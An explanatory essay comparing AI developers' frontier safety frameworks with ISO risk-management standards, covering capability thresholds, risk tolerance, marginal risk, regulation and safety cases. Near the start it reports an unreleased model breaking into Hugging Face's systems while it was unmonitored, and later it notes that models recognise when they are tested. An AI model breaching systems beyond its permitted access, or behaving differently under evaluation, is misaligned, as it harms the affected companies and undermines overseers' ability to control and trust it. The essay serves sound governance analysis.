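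OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its Astra model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them. With the right tools and access, it does so without a person guiding each step.

The process fails if the developer misjudges what a model can do. Earlier in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated the model's abilities, according to its chief scientist, quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A factory would make the same mistake if it switched on the light beam in front of a press only when it expected a hand to cross. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for its most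 capable training runs. In August it announced it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023.

### Five frameworks beside the ISO standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led research memo, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards from both families: ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, Guide 51 and ISO 14971. Ziosi and colleagues compared published texts, and they note that companies may do more internally.

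| Step | What the standards ask for | What the five developers publish |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Criteria based on likelihood and consequences | Capability thresholds, mostly in words and seldom with reasons |
| Identification | A broad search for sources of risk, events and impacts | A list of severe risks chosen in advance |
| Analysis | Several techniques, leading to an estimate of likelihood and severity | Mainly model tests, with no clear route from score to estimate |
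| Evaluation | A comparison of the risk with the criteria, which Guide 51 repeats after risk reduction | A comparison of the model's abilities with the thresholds |
| Treatment | Justified measures, a plan and a check of the residual risk | Possible safeguards, few plans and some checks of residual risk |

**Criteria.** Developers rarely explain why they set a threshold where they do. Anthropic is among the most explicit, saying that its AI Safety Levels loosely follow the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It is also unclear whether levels are comparable across risks. If "Critical" means a different combination of probability and severity for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, a company with two models at that level cannot tell which needs attention first.

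**Identification.** The standards set out a procedure for finding risks, whereas developers mostly start from a list of risks they have already chosen. OpenAI includes a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's conditions are similar but omit measurability. Such conditions keep the work manageable, but "measurable" could exclude a danger that nobody has yet learned to test for. Developers use red-teaming to find new risks and to test safeguards, often without specifying which. A team told to break a filter for biology questions is unlikely to discover a risk outside biology.

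**Analysis.** Ziosi and colleagues found that developers tend not to explain clearly how test results translate into likelihood and severity. A developer may report that its model answers difficult virology questions as well as an expert, but it seldom explains how much more likely that makes an attack. Some developers also use earlier models to decide how much testing a new one needs. ISO 14971 allows a manufacturer to reuse the analysis of a similar device, but only after systematically checking how differences between the devices could affect hazardous situations. Ziosi and colleagues could not establish whether AI developers do this.

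**Evaluation.** Developers connect results to decisions more concretely than ISO 31000 does. Meta's options, for example, are to stop development, withhold the model or release it. Guide 51 separates the choice of safeguards from the decision to release by having the risk evaluated again after the safeguards are in place. Microsoft also separates the two, but few other developers do.

For risk treatment, developers list safeguards that ISO/IEC 23894 rarely covers, such as releasing a model in stages so that others can prepare. They usually sort safeguards into those against misuse and those against theft of the model. Most of these safeguards are what Guide 51 calls guards. Guide 51 places safe design before guards, so a developer that followed it would first ask whether it could leave the dangerous ability out of the model.

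The frameworks also contain practices that the standards lack, such as early-warning triggers. Microsoft first looks for leading indicators of a dangerous ability and runs a deeper assessment only if it finds them. Anthropic's process also has two stages. Guide 51 gives detailed guidance on risk analysis but includes no such trigger. Triggers suit a company that produces many versions of a model and cannot put each one through months of expert testing.

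Another practice in the developers' frameworks is testing by outsiders, including attempts to defeat the safeguards. Google also gives models extra tools during tests, because users are likely to add such tools later. Several developers have channels for reporting incidents or breaches of the framework. ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address such channels.

### From a tolerable risk to a test score

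Earlier in 2025, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues proposed rebuilding developers' risk management around methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their paper, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, tries to supply the missing link between test scores and risk. Most of the team work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk.

The process starts with a risk tolerance, preferably expressed as a probability and a severity per year. The developer then chooses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as how often people get round them. Whenever the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator must reach a matching value. If the safeguards cannot achieve this, development stops.

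A simplified calculation shows how the values fit together. Suppose a developer will tolerate one additional major cyberattack in 100 years, or 0.01 a year. Each year, 20 criminal groups would use the model to attempt one, and experts think its help raises each group's chance of success by 0.5 percentage points. Without safeguards, the developer should expect 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 additional attacks a year, ten times its limit. If safeguards deny the model's help to a share *s* of the groups, the condition is:

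20 × 0.005 × (1 − *s*) ≤ 0.01

The safeguards must therefore stop at least 90% of the groups. If the next model gives twice as much help, they must stop 95%. According to Campos and colleagues, any two of the tolerance, the model's ability and the strength of the safeguards determine the third.

The 0.5 is the hardest number to determine. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts, who could say, for instance, which task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. Scores on a test made of such tasks would have a real-world meaning that most benchmark scores lack. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking tasks to risk in this way is still difficult.

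They also recommend open-ended red-teaming that is not limited to listed risks, and doing most of the analysis before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date. They think regulators should set the risk tolerance, as they do in aviation, and that developers should set and document their own until then.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, also at SaferAI, turned this proposal into 65 weighted criteria and used them to grade all twelve published frameworks. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed every score. Firm commitments scored higher than statements that the company "may" do something.

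| Part of risk management | Highest score | Median | Score for combining the best answer on each criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Treatment | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows how high a company could score by copying what others already do. For governance, it could reach 75%, which suggests that most of the shortfall comes from not adopting known practices. For analysis and evaluation, it could reach only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues think the necessary methods may not exist yet.

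No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Some defined only severity, such as xAI, which gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. The same was true for finding previously unknown kinds of risk.

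Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so the percentages do not measure how safe the companies are. A company can ignore its own document, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised. The grading also checked whether a process exists, not whether it is good, so a company could earn points for a threshold that is far too high. Rankings depend on the method too. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

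The three studies are less independent than they look. Campos co-wrote all of them, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that ranked third. But their central finding, that no developer states what probability of disaster it accepts, is easy to check against the frameworks.

Some of the scores are also out of date. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but version 3, from February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause regardless of what other developers do.

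### Whether a threshold needs a probability

Critics object that a capability threshold covers only one factor in risk. A model that can find security flaws is much more dangerous when a million anonymous users can access it than when only 20 vetted researchers can. Campos and colleagues add that every developer accepts some level of risk when it chooses its safeguards. If the developer never states that level, outsiders cannot judge it or notice when it rises.

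The case for thresholds is that developers can test what a model can do but cannot yet estimate how likely a catastrophe is. In the cyberattack example, suppose experts put the model's help anywhere between 0.05 and 5 percentage points. The developer would need no safeguards at the low end but would have to stop 99% of the groups at the high end. That range gives little guidance, whereas the developer can find out within days whether a model can break into a test network. It can also act before anyone is harmed, which matters if the first disaster might be irreversible.

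Testing abilities is harder than this argument implies, as the Hugging Face breach showed, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Many thresholds are also too vague to test. Stelling and colleagues criticise the use of phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without an explanation of what counts as meaningful. One OpenAI threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, is more precise. A model reaches it if it makes this research progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months.

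A framework should still include the probability, even though the defenders are right that a threshold makes a better trigger than a very uncertain probability. A developer whose safeguards stop 90% of the groups is in effect assuming that the model's help adds no more than 0.5 percentage points. If it published that assumption and the experts' range, other people could question them. The developer would also know that it should study how much the model helps criminals before it spends more on the other estimates.

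### Marginal risk

Several frameworks rely on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. This comparison is often sensible, because a model protects nobody by withholding information that criminals can already find with a search engine. The 0.5 percentage points in the example are a marginal figure, because they measure how much the model adds to what the groups could do without it.

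Because the baseline can move, the total added risk can exceed the limit even if no developer does. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model raises a group's chance of success by 0.05 percentage points over the best model already available. Each release adds 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01 attacks a year, which equals the limit. After ten releases, the total is 0.1 a year, ten times the limit.

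Stelling and colleagues found clauses that allow this kind of drift by letting OpenAI and Anthropic consider competitors' practices when judging their own safeguards. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection. One argument for such a clause is that a careful developer that holds back alone may prevent little harm, but every other developer could use the same reasoning.

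Under Guide 51, the limit on tolerable risk normally gets stricter over time, because good manufacturers make safer products affordable and so raise the standard for the rest. But a clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards in response to competitors allows the least careful developer to lower the standard for everyone.

A fixed baseline prevents the drift. In its middle tier for chemical and biological threats, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares the help a model gives novices with what they could get from the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. However, this comparison will eventually flag help that people can get almost anywhere. A developer could avoid both problems by reporting two figures: the risk its model adds to what rivals already offer, and the total increase in risk since a fixed date.

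### European and Californian rules

The EU AI Act has separate obligations for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks with large-scale effects. Developers can show they comply by following a code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code must give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria.

The code partly settles the dispute over thresholds by requiring developers both to define risk tiers by what a model can do and to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be in words, such as "low", instead of numbers.

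California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must cover capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and risks from the developer's own use of its models. It must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. The law does not name any international standard or require developers to comply with one.

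Fines under SB 53 can reach $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. These fines give developers a reason to write vaguely, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate safeguards" than a promise to stop 90% of misuse attempts. ISO 14971 reduces this problem by requiring manufacturers to include objective criteria in their plans.

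OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, to meet both sets of rules. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The newer document cites ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI framework as influences, but not ISO 31000, Guide 51 or ISO 14971.

OpenAI's current framework nevertheless comes closer to those standards than the frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues compared. OpenAI now estimates severity and probability for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, though its approach to manipulation is still exploratory. It assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and does not release a model if that risk exceeds an acceptable level. It must record why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that judgment. If OpenAI cannot rule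 out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having done so, as it has in the past.

The document does not state what probability OpenAI finds acceptable. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk of 500 deaths might therefore be covered only by the newer document.

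### Safety cases and outside review

OpenAI has also begun to adopt the safety case, a structured argument, used in engineering, that a system is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, recommends that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

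OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, connects safety evidence to decisions at three stages: research, use by staff and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. The board's safety committee oversees the process, and outside organisations test the most capable models before release.

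Product-safety practice concentrates on the finished product. Reviewing an AI model before staff use it adds an earlier check because a model, unlike a shredder that is still being designed, can do damage during training or testing. A safety case also requires a developer to consider more than a threshold does. To argue that Astra is safe to release, OpenAI would need evidence about what it can do, and also about who will use it, how well the safeguards work and what happens if they fail.

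The main weakness is that the company both writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough. UL 4600, the standard for self-driving vehicles, requires an independent assessment of the safety case. OpenAI supports two California bills that could help, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

The value of an audit would depend largely on what the auditors may examine. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provided for an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In the cyberattack example, such a reviewer could confirm that the developer had tested its safeguards and filed the results, but could not object that 90% was too low.
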